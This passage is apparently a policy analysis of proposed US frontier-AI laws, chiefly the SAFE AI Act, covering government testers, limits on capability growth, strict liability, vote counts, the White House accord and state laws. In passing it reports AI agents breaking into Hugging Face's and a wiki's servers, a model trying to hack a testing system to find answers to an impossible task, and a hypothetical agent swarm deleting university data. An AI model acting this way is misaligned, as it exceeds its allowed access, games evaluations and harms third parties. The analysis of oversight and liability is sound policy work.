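Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package". In his September post, he had also asked how AI would affect jobs, taxes and energy costs, and he said he was working on major legislation on those subjects too. As part of this wider agenda, he wants to make developers pay more of their data centers' electricity costs and disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

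Combining these subjects in one bill could attract members of Congress who care more about electricity bills than about pathogens, but it also gives opponents more to object to. A company that could accept safety testing might fight a copyright rule much harder, because disclosure could expose it to expensive lawsuits. Separate bills would let Congress pass the safety measures without waiting for agreement on the others.

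### Models that are never released

A release licence would not cover a research model that a company never plans to sell, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The coalition therefore has good reason to demand evaluation before internal use as well.

The July FRONTIER Act was stronger on this point because its safety frameworks and emergency orders covered internal use. But it did not require anyone to examine a model before a company used it on its own servers. A licensing law could require such an examination by making companies seek approval before they give a new model access to their research systems. The regulator would then have to approve experiments as well as products, so it would need far more staff and much closer access to the companies.

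## The SAFE AI Act: government testers, limits on growth and liability

The SAFE AI Act would place government testers inside AI companies to examine each new model before the company used it, including models the company never planned to release. Its full name is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. Two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, are sponsoring it with Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah. They released an outline on 19 November 2026, the same day as Trahan's summary, and a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

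Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three frontier bills and the only bipartisan one. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor, but she has been interested in the subject for some time. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that she proposed an AI bill of her own in August. She also has a conservative reason to leave state laws alone. In the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), she says the bill "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own".

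Maloy describes a milder bill than Hashim and colleagues do. She says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems "go into wide use", but the draft would require tests before a company's own staff use a model. If the sponsors have to bargain for more Republican votes, the tests before internal use could be among the first provisions they have to defend.

### Government testers on site

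Unlike the private verifiers in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, SAFE's evaluators would work for the government, so a company couldn't choose a lenient evaluator or drop a strict one. Similarly, federal examiners have long worked inside the largest banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

An evaluator who is on site every day can ask about a problem while the staff are still deciding what to do. When OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run in June, an on-site evaluator could have objected that day. The evaluator could also have accepted the staff's explanation, since the staff knew the test better than any outsider would.

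SAFE's testing before internal use fills a gap that *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found in an earlier Senate bill. MIRI wanted companies to tell the government about a system before training began or before they used it internally. Otherwise, it argued, officials can't be confident that they know what companies are creating until the public has it. SAFE would give officials that knowledge before internal use, and evaluators on site would probably also hear about a large training run before it started, because it takes months to plan.

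Defining when internal use begins is harder. Companies try out unfinished versions of a model throughout training, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was being tested at the time. If testing counts as use, the government would have to test a model before its maker could, but if it doesn't, the rule would not cover that attack, the summer's worst incident. A better rule might depend on what the model can access. A company could run any version in a sealed system, but the evaluators would have to test a version before the company connected it to the internet or to its research computers.

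Government testers can also cause accidents, as AISI did in July. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, mentions another case AISI reported that month, in which a model tried to break into the institute's testing system to find the answers to an impossible task. SAFE's evaluators would do the same kind of work, so they would need safeguards against escapes at least as strong as the companies'.

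### Standards and the power to stop a model

Models would have to meet safety standards that the government sets, as the coalition's September letter demanded.

A standard for biological weapons could build on a method described in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds. A government standard could set a limit on the difference, which would be 25 percentage points if 5 percent of novices succeeded alone and 30 percent succeeded with the model.

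Hashim and colleagues report that the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary would also have an emergency power, which Jacobs describes as targeted, for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". The power to block a release therefore appears to be much broader. For example, a company that had lost track of its agents might fail a standard, and the secretary could keep its model off the market before any harm occurred.

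Anthropic wanted a much higher bar. Its leaked October draft would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A judge can apply a fixed number more easily than "unacceptably dangerous", but nobody can prove before a release exactly how much harm a model will do. Still, the looser test gives a lot of discretion to a secretary who would at first answer to Trump. The sponsors promise companies "due process", but how much that protects them depends on how quickly they can get a hearing and what the secretary has to prove there. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

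### How to limit growth

According to Hashim and colleagues, SAFE is the first bill to deal directly with how fast AI improves. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, could require a company to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and could do the same for "inputs to the development of frontier models", such as computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight".

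Under this wording, the company appears to write its own limit and CAISI enforces it. If so, a company could propose a limit too high for it ever to reach, and the clause would do little unless CAISI could reject the proposal.

A limit on capabilities requires a way to measure them. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how many hours they would take a skilled person. Suppose a company's best model can handle 16-hour tasks and the limit lets that figure double once a year. If the next model can handle 60-hour tasks, the company has broken the limit by accident, because it can't know a model's abilities until it has trained it. It would then have to leave the model unused for nearly two years, until the limit rose to 60 hours, and the model could still be stolen during that time.

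Inputs are easier to control because a company knows how much computing power it plans to use. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an earlier proposal, would limit the yearly growth of a model's *training footprint*, all the computing operations that went into it. This includes the operations used for any older model it was built from, so a company can't reset the count by retraining last year's model. An OOM (order of magnitude) is a factor of ten, so 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. A company that had used 10²⁷ operations for its last model could use about 1.6 × 10²⁷ a year later and would need five years to reach 10²⁸.

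This limit is looser than it looks, because researchers also find ways to get more out of the same computing power. If their methods became twice as efficient every year, effective growth would be about 3.2 times a year, and the company would get the equivalent of a tenfold increase in two years rather than five. Companies can also improve a model after *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that existing rules are vulnerable because they assume progress comes from making that stage bigger. A limit on inputs would have to cover the later stages of training and the computing power a company uses for experiments, and CAISI would probably have to tighten it as methods improved.

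A commenter on *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* raised another problem. If the world's supply of chips keeps growing while companies may not use them for training, someone could fairly easily rush ahead and build a model far better than the best existing one. This could be a foreign company, or an American one as soon as the limit ends. The commenter suggested slowing growth without completely suppressing it. CAISI could also lift the limit in steps, which would avoid a sudden jump in the US but wouldn't restrain companies abroad.

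The simplest limit is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. This is the first of four options in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. During the pause, companies might have to spend all their computing power on running existing models. The project would start with the pause because inspectors could check that a company is doing no training more easily than that it is doing only a permitted amount. It would move later to options that would work better if officials could manage them.

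CAISI might try to impose such a pause by setting the limit on growth at zero. Companies would certainly sue and have a decent case, because the Supreme Court has said that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make a decision of great economic importance, and a clause about the rate of growth doesn't clearly allow an agency to stop growth altogether. If the sponsors want CAISI to have that power, the bill should grant it explicitly.

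### Why the clause could forbid automated research

Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect use the clause to ban fully automated AI research. The most direct way is through the requirement for human oversight. If CAISI specified that a person must choose the experiments and approve every training run, a company whose models did both themselves would break the rule, however slowly the models improved. A limit on inputs could have a similar effect by capping how much computing power AI agents may use for research.

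This avoids much of the trouble Wiener and Hickenlooper would have in defining recursive self-improvement. Congress would not have to decide now how much of the work people must do. CAISI could let models write code, as they already do, and set the limit at a greater degree of automation.

Much would depend on how "meaningful" is defined, though. If agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and one researcher approves them all in an eight-hour shift, the researcher has about 29 seconds for each. The company could still truthfully report that a person had approved every experiment. CAISI would need to specify how many decisions one person may handle, or what that person must have read, and on-site evaluators would have to check whether the company complied.

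The clause also allows CAISI to act without requiring it to. If CAISI officials saw automated research as the way to beat China, they could choose not to restrict it. Hickenlooper asked Congress to consider a ban of its own, which would not depend on officials choosing to impose it.

### When a model harms a stranger

Suppose OpenAI's agents had destroyed Hugging Face's data instead of copying some of it. Hugging Face would probably have sued for *negligence*, and would have had to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. Most of the evidence would have been in OpenAI's records. OpenAI could have argued that other developers ran such tests similarly and that nobody could have foreseen hundreds of agents working together. Many courts also refuse to award damages for negligence if the loss is purely financial, so a victim might be unable to recover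 the cost of investigating a break-in that damaged nothing.

*Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe. But experts say existing US law may not cover rogue agents. If they are right, victims might lose the lawsuits that the administration's policy depends on.

SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim and colleagues' short description of the rule doesn't mention carelessness. If the final text doesn't either, an injured third party would have to prove only that the developer's model took an unintended action and that the action caused the loss. Lawyers call this *strict liability*. Courts already apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, where a company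 pays for the damage even if it took every precaution.

Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs in this category because some of its risk to digital infrastructure will remain whatever developers do. Strict liability would shift that remaining risk to the developer from the strangers who bear it under negligence, giving the developer a reason to run fewer dangerous tests and to run them more carefully. Courts could adopt Porcaro's view without Congress, but only state by state, and some would refuse.

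Senators have considered other approaches. The duty of care in the September draft that Stan described is much closer to negligence. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses the models.

It is unclear whether SAFE's rule would cover misuse. Suppose a criminal tricks a model into attacking a hospital, which the developer never intended. If only the developer's intention counts, the developer would have to pay for its customers' crimes, and a company that published an open model might have to pay for whatever strangers did with modified copies. If the user's intention counts too, the developer wouldn't be liable, and in every lawsuit it would look for a user who had wanted the result. This second, narrower reading seems closer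 to what worried Congress in the summer, which was attacks that no user had asked for.

"Third parties" would include Hugging Face and the owner of the German wiki, who had no dealings with OpenAI over its agents. The term would probably not include a customer whose database an agent deletes, because that customer has a contract with the developer. Such contracts usually limit what the developer owes.

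Even a generous liability rule would leave some harms uncompensated. The wiki's operator lost some hours of work, which is too little to justify the cost of a lawsuit, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Owners of nuclear plants have to carry insurance and help pay for a large accident at any other plant, and Congress could require something similar of AI developers.

Strict liability also gives companies a reason not to search for incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins only by searching its own records. Under SAFE, each discovery could have led to a lawsuit that Anthropic would likely have lost. The liability rule therefore needs the bill's incident reporting and on-site evaluators, which would make it harder for companies to ignore incidents. Congress could also reduce the damages for companies that find and report an incident themselves.

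### One model under three bills

Halden, a hypothetical large AI company, has just trained its most powerful model. In March it wants to use 2,000 copies of the model to design and run AI experiments, with a few people supervising. In June some of the copies break into a university's servers and delete research data worth $5 million. In October Halden wants to sell the model to the public.

Assume that all three bills are in force and that Trahan's revision keeps the verifiers and emergency orders of the July version.

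| Question | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the model before research starts in March? | Nobody, though a private verifier reviews Halden's precautions | Nobody, because the licence concerns release | Government evaluators |
| Who could stop the research? | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is present or impending | Nobody, through the licence | The commerce secretary in an emergency; CAISI could also require more human oversight |
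| Who decides on the release in October? | Halden, unless the secretary issues an emergency order | The regulator, after a private evaluation | Halden, if the model meets the standards and the secretary doesn't block it |
| Who pays the university? | Halden, if the university wins under existing law | The same | Halden, probably without proof of carelessness |

Under FRONTIER, Halden could start its research in March without asking anyone for permission. It would have to follow its own safety framework, which would now cover self-improvement. Its verifier might object that a few people can't supervise 2,000 agents, but Halden could refuse to add more people. After the break-in, Halden would have 72 hours to report a loss of control, so the government would learn of the problem from Halden in June.

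MONITOR would be strict in October but too late to affect the research, since the model might by then have spent seven months helping to build its successor. A refusal would keep the older model off the market, but Halden could keep using both models internally. Schiff's interest in pacing suggests that the bill could expand to cover the research too.

SAFE would require a test in March, when the results could still affect the research. CAISI could make Halden keep more people involved or limit the computing power the agents used. The evaluators might still miss the danger, since testing one copy for a few days may not reveal what 2,000 copies do together over three months. In that case the university would be better off than under the other bills, as long as Halden couldn't use the model's passing the government test as a defense. The final text should rule that defense out, because otherwise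 a weak test would protect the company and leave the university to pay for the harm.

### Staff, secrets and missing tests

SAFE would need evaluators who understand frontier models. Twenty evaluators at each of five companies, at $500,000 a person including equipment, would cost $50 million a year, half of what Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have authorized for CAISI. That cost is manageable, but hiring 100 good evaluators would be much harder, because AI companies pay such people far more than the government does.

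People disagree about whether this is a reason to use private verifiers instead. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defended the June draft's private verifiers on the ground that "the tests don't exist yet" and somebody has to develop them quickly. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government has to do the work first because there is no independent private market for checking AI developers yet, and that it can hand the work over gradually if good firms appear. Starting with the government seems better. Neither a public evaluator nor a private firm would have proven tests, but the private firm would also have a client to please. The government could still pay private specialists to develop methods.

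Government evaluators are not automatically independent, either. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argued that a federal review with staff from intelligence agencies and heavy industry influence would be no better than trusting chief executives. An evaluator who spends years at one company may also start to adopt its views. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission moves its inspectors to other plants after some years to prevent this, and CAISI could do the same.

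Companies will object that evaluators would see their most valuable secrets. An evaluator who learns how one company trains its models could later work for another company, and a foreign spy might seek the job. Federal employees who leak trade secrets already commit a crime, and evaluators who work on the company's premises don't need to take a copy of the model away. These protections would reduce the risk without removing it, but a company that gives thousands of its own employees access to its secrets already accepts some of that risk.

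The public has the opposite worry, that evaluators will find something alarming and keep it secret. An intelligence agency might even prefer secrecy if a model had found useful weaknesses in foreign software. Congress could require a public summary of every evaluation and a full version for its own committees, as the July FRONTIER Act did for emergency orders.

The lack of agreed tests is the most serious of these problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that there are no agreed ways to evaluate recursive self-improvement, loss of control or even a model's abilities with weapons and cyberattacks, and that a plan OpenAI published in June left CAISI to develop them later with the companies it would be evaluating. SAFE would depend on the same unfinished science, because its binding standards would need reliable tests.

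A test can reveal danger even if no test can prove safety. If novices succeed at simulating an attack six times as often with a model's help as without it, officials can act on that result. They learn much less if the novices show no improvement, because a better test might have given a different result. Testing under SAFE's standards could therefore reveal some dangerous models fairly soon, but passing would not give a company good reason to call its model safe.

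### Eighteen months

Hashim and colleagues say the bill's biggest problem is timing. The emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, which would be quick for Congress, those measures would start in January 2029, the month he leaves office. His administration would write the standards and hire the evaluators, and his successor would do most of the enforcing.

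Amodei and Clark of Anthropic both warned of dangers that could arrive by 2027. The dangers could easily come a year later than that, and SAFE's main protections would still be too late. Until those protections begin, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model but might not know which one, because the evaluators who should find it would not have started work.

The delay exists because an agency has to propose its rules, take comments and answer them, and the process can stall. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report still wasn't settled. The July FRONTIER Act wasn't clearly faster, since its deadlines for writing licensing rules and hiring verifiers also added up to about 18 months, even if the government issued a licence as soon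 as the rules were due.

But some of SAFE's measures could start before the rules are finished. Evaluators could begin reading records inside the companies while CAISI was still writing the standards, and a simple duty to report any break-in by a company's AI agents could take effect the day the president signed the bill. Congress could also give each company 60 days to submit its own limit on growth. The first limits would probably be generous, but CAISI would have specific figures to challenge.

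## What could become law while Trump is president

Any of these bills needs either Donald Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. The Congress that meets in January 2027 will end at about the same time as Trump's term, so Democrats would have to win another election to pass the bills under a new president.

### Counting the votes

The new Senate will have 54 Democrats, two independents who sit with them (Bernie Sanders and Angus King of Maine) and 44 Republicans. In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats by 5 December, two more than the minimum in Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). Two Louisiana seats were still going to runoffs, so the final total will be 260 to 262. The table assumes that every member votes and that all Democrats vote the same way.

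| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260–262 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats probably won't all vote the same way. Sanders wants to pause advanced AI and John Hickenlooper wants American AI to be the best in the world, so a bill that satisfies one of them could lose the other's vote. In the House, the party can pass a bill even if 42 of its members vote against it. In the Senate, a bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes no.

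An override would be harder in the Senate than in the House, because 11 is a quarter of Republican senators, while 30 is about a sixth of House Republicans.

Whether a bill becomes law depends more on Trump than on the four Republicans needed to end debate. If he wanted to sign a bill, far more than four would probably vote for it. He endorsed the November energy bill on data centers' grid costs, and 73 senators voted to begin debate on it. Democrats and their allies had only 47 seats at the time, so at least 26 Republicans voted yes. If Trump didn't want to sign a bill, he would veto it even if four Republicans helped it pass the Senate. For the same reason, Democrats would gain little on AI by abolishing the 60-vote rule, which they could do with a simple majority.

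Trump could also do nothing for ten days and let a bill become law without his signature. He might prefer that to signing a bill about a danger he has called a hoax, or to vetoing it and having to defend the veto after the next incident.

### The Republicans who have backed safety bills

Seven Republicans have put their names to bills on the gravest risks, and they accept quite different things.

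| Republican | Proposal | What they accept |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Josh Hawley, Missouri | Evaluation bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat | A federal program to assess and monitor AI systems |
| Sen. John Kennedy, Louisiana | His own kill switch bill | A shutdown mechanism that developers must build in |
| Rep. Jay Obernolte, California; Rep. Scott Franklin, Florida; Rep. Erin Houchin, Indiana | July version of the FRONTIER Act | Outside audits and emergency orders, if federal law overrides state frontier laws |
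| Rep. Nathaniel Moran, Texas | AI Kill Switch Act | Government shutdown orders, with state laws left alone |
| Rep. Celeste Maloy, Utah | SAFE AI Act | Government testers and standards, with states free to go further |

Hawley demands more than Kennedy does. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed the leaders of Congress for a vote on their bill and told them that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Kennedy announced a bill that week for an AI kill switch, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). A kill switch is a much smaller demand than the federal testing Hawley wants, and someone who accepts it may not accept testing.

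House Republicans disagree among themselves about state laws, so Democrats may be able to win some of their votes without giving up California's law, though probably not Obernolte's vote.

Two Republican senators and five Republican representatives are still far short of the eleven and 28 needed to override a veto. Other Republicans could vote for a bill they didn't sponsor, but overriding their own president is a bigger step than sponsoring a bill he might ignore. The Republicans who kept their seats in a bad election also tend to come from safe seats, where a primary opponent with Trump's support is a greater threat than a Democrat.

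Moran argues that fellow Republicans who want to win in 2028 should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast, Hashim and colleagues report. He is also starting the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. It would be the first caucus in Congress devoted to the safety and security risks of advanced AI, according to Newsweek.

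A caucus is an informal group that can help members find cosponsors and agree on a text before a committee takes it up. It can't send a bill to the floor or issue a subpoena. Beyer sponsors the SAFE AI Act and Moran sponsors the Kill Switch Act, so a joint bill is conceivable. Another new group, the Innovators Caucus, has a similar balance of parties but a different purpose. Its founders, Republican Russell Fry of South Carolina and Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, want small AI businesses to have a say in a federal framework.

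### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

In a post on 14 September, Trump gave economic reasons for dismissing the warnings about AI. He wrote that AI "taking over the World" and destroying humanity was a hoax, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He predicted that AI and data centers would do more for the economy than oil or the internet had, and said that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

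In early November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

Trump's position had shifted somewhat, since a person who thinks the danger is a hoax has no reason to want guardrails. But his two November remarks are consistent if the guardrails are ones that companies adopt voluntarily, and nothing he said that month committed him to a law. The second remark might also be narrower than it sounds, because he made it to foreign leaders and may have been thinking partly of their rules for American companies. He was still enthusiastic about the industry. Reuters reports that on 6 November he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH"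 by embracing AI.

His administration has done more than these remarks suggest. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a shift among senior officials after April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking abilities. Until then, they had mostly dismissed the security risks and concentrated on overriding state laws. By July, the government was reviewing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its broad launch. Officials who already review models informally might not object much to a law that let them continue, and they could help Democrats more than another Republican cosponsor would.

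### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding", which means that nobody can sue over it.

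The accord originally had no dates. Five days after the signing, Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on the deadlines below, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

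| What each company promised | By | Nearest requirement in the Democrats' bills |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | No close equivalent |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | Verifiers whom the government approves, or government testers |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 | A public safety framework that the company must follow |
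| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 | Standards that the government sets (SAFE only) |
| Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | 31 January 2027 | Reports to a regulator |

The accord and the bills cover many of the same subjects, and the White House now accepts in principle that outsiders should check frontier developers. The controls also address what went wrong in the summer, as they are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

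But each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no set date for finishing their work, so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The promise about the board is only an aim. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board, which limits how independent any board committee can be. None of the five promises lets the government block a model or fine anyone.

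The companies' promises may have a little legal force anyway. If a company announced an auditor it never hired, the Federal Trade Commission might treat that as deceiving the public. The commission's chairman helps lead the task force, so he will at least know what the companies promised.

Two weeks before the accord, the coalition had objected to earlier promises of this kind in the letter that ARI published, writing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". This applies to the accord too, because a company under pressure to release a model before a rival could stop complying.

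Democrats could still use the accord as a starting point for legislation. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Trump would find it awkward to veto a bill that made his own accord compulsory, and companies would struggle to argue that they couldn't do what they had promised to do by January. Democrats could then bargain for government approval of the auditors and a duty to publish their findings. The danger is that Republicans would treat the accord as sufficient, either as it stands or after passing it into law word for word.

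### Attaching rules to a must-pass bill

Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that Democrats could try to put AI rules into bills that Congress must pass each year. One such bill, the defense authorization for 2026, included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

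Those provisions governed the government's own use of AI, not when companies like OpenAI may release a model. A defense bill could go further by requiring companies that sell AI to the military to accept outside testing. Republicans could support this as a security measure, but it would bind a frontier developer only if it wanted military contracts.

The Senate still needs 60 votes to end debate on a defense bill, and Trump can still veto it, but doing so is politically riskier for him than vetoing a separate AI bill. In December 2020, he vetoed the defense authorization, partly because it didn't repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits, and the Senate overrode him by 81 votes to 13. Republicans who voted to override him were also voting for military pay and weapons. They might override him again if a defense bill included an AI provision they could tolerate, but if they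 disliked the provision, they could refuse to pass the bill until Democrats removed it.

Timing is another drawback. Congress usually finishes the defense authorization in December, so the first one the new majority writes may not reach Trump until the end of 2027. Spending bills are due earlier, by the start of the fiscal year on 1 October. They can give CAISI more money for testing, or bar agencies from spending money to carry out, for example, Trump's order against state AI laws. These provisions normally last only a year, and they are a poor way to impose lasting duties on private companies.

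### Hearings and subpoenas

From January, Democrats can investigate without Republican votes. Reuters reports that lawmakers and advocates expect control of the committees to help them build support for action if AI causes real harm. Ted Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to the House Democratic leadership, according to Solender.

The accord's deadlines fall just before and just after Democrats take over the committees, so in February a committee could ask all six companies which auditors they had hired, what the auditors were allowed to see and what the new internal standards require. It could then subpoena the auditors' contracts and reports. This wouldn't make the accord binding, but Congress could find out whether the companies are keeping to it and publish the findings.

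Hearings could also settle some disputed facts. Committees could question the OpenAI staff who let a suspicious test run in June, or ask for the test results behind the report that some unreleased models are hard to control. They can also question officials such as Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who would enforce much of the FRONTIER and SAFE Acts if they passed while he was in office. Hashim and colleagues report that he is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December over Nvidia.

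A committee can't order a company to delay a model or fix a weakness. If a company refuses a subpoena, the committee can ask its chamber to hold the company in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to Trump. Congress can go to court itself, but that may take longer than the two years it has. Large companies usually cooperate at least partly, because a public refusal looks bad and they want something from Congress.

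### A crisis

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, said in September, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Mills similarly thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition.

Solender gives examples of big bipartisan laws that followed crises. After the pandemic and the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion bill on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades. These laws show that the parties can cooperate after a shock, but President Biden supported all three, so they are weaker evidence that a crisis would lead eleven Republican senators to defy a president of their own party.

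A crisis might instead change Trump's mind. He would not need to admit he was wrong about the hoax, because he has already said he doesn't mind guardrails.

The summer's incidents were a mild version of this test, and they led to several bills, a White House accord and many speeches, but no law on frontier models. A worse incident, such as one that shut down hospitals in several states for a week, might lead Congress to pass one. Legislators would then write it quickly, and they would write a better law if committees had already examined a draft. This is a good reason to hold votes in 2027 on bills that Trump is likely to veto.

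Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan, though. If the first serious loss of control or engineered pathogen were also the worst, the law would come too late to prevent it.

### State laws

Trump can't veto a state law. California's next governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on AI safety in January. If the legislature adopted the proposals in Gavin Newsom's November report, some of the measures Democrats want from Congress could become law in California first. California's law applies to companies that do business in the state, so it has effects well beyond California.

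Congress could override these laws only if both houses agreed, and the election gave Democrats control of both from January 2027. That should protect state AI laws from Congress until 2029, unless Democrats give them up in a deal. All three of the new frontier bills leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The remaining threats to state laws are in the courts, where the Justice Department can argue that a law burdens commerce between states or conflicts with existing federal law. A judge could suspend the law during the case. States also lack some of the federal government's powers. California can't control chip exports, negotiate with China or see classified intelligence about a model's abilities, and its inspectors would have trouble getting into a data center in Texas. A few states also can't do much about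 a developer that doesn't release its model and does no business there.

### The case against new federal rules

Republicans and companies make three main arguments, about China, innovation and the need for one national standard.

**China.** Trump and other opponents of regulation say that American companies would lose their lead if they had to slow down while Chinese ones did not. This is a serious objection to a pause but a weaker one to testing, which might take weeks for each model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on X that he would accept a pause that was verifiable and "truly global", including China, but thought it unlikely. Without such a pause, he would "pace the frontier in democracies with strong regulation" and hold China back by controlling chip exports, protecting labs from theft, and cracking down on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on a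 stronger model's answers.

If those measures fail, only the democracies will have slowed down. But a company with weak security may be losing its models to China however fast it builds them, so the security rules in these bills could protect the American lead rather than reduce it.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with overly burdensome rules. Whitesides replies that Congress has other options besides doing nothing and banning AI. That's true, but nobody has a good estimate of how much any of the three bills would cost.

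Unusually, leading companies have asked for some of this, which also weakens the argument. In September, Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all supported slowing down. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former White House chief of staff, told the Associated Press "I've never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation", according to Stanciuc. A skeptic can answer that big companies may like rules that their smaller rivals can't afford, though the three bills are aimed mainly at the largest developers.

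A more careful version of the objection is that Congress will write rules that soon go out of date. Andrew Freedman of Fathom said in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He was supporting the July FRONTIER Act, which leaves the tests to verifiers. SAFE instead addresses the problem by letting an agency update its standards.

**One national standard.** Companies would rather obey one law than fifty, though so far only a few states regulate frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus among regulators around published safety frameworks, and a company that has written one for California can probably reuse most of it elsewhere. Compliance would become more expensive if states began to require different tests of the same model.

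Some supporters of state laws are open to a national standard. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said such a standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts", ArcaMax reports. Bullock thought the June draft by Lori Trahan and Obernolte was the best federal framework proposed so far, but that its sweeping override of state laws would make the country worse off. He wanted Congress to fix the draft rather than drop it.

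Preemption is also the most valuable thing Democrats have to offer Trump, who has wanted it since 2025. Narrowly overriding state laws in exchange for binding federal standards and government testers might be a good trade, particularly for people in the many states with no law on frontier AI. But it would be a bad trade if Trump's appointees then declined to enforce the federal rules, because the states could no longer step in. Democrats could reduce that risk by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as the July FRONTIER Act did, or by restoring state powers if the federal rules are late.

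### Forecasts

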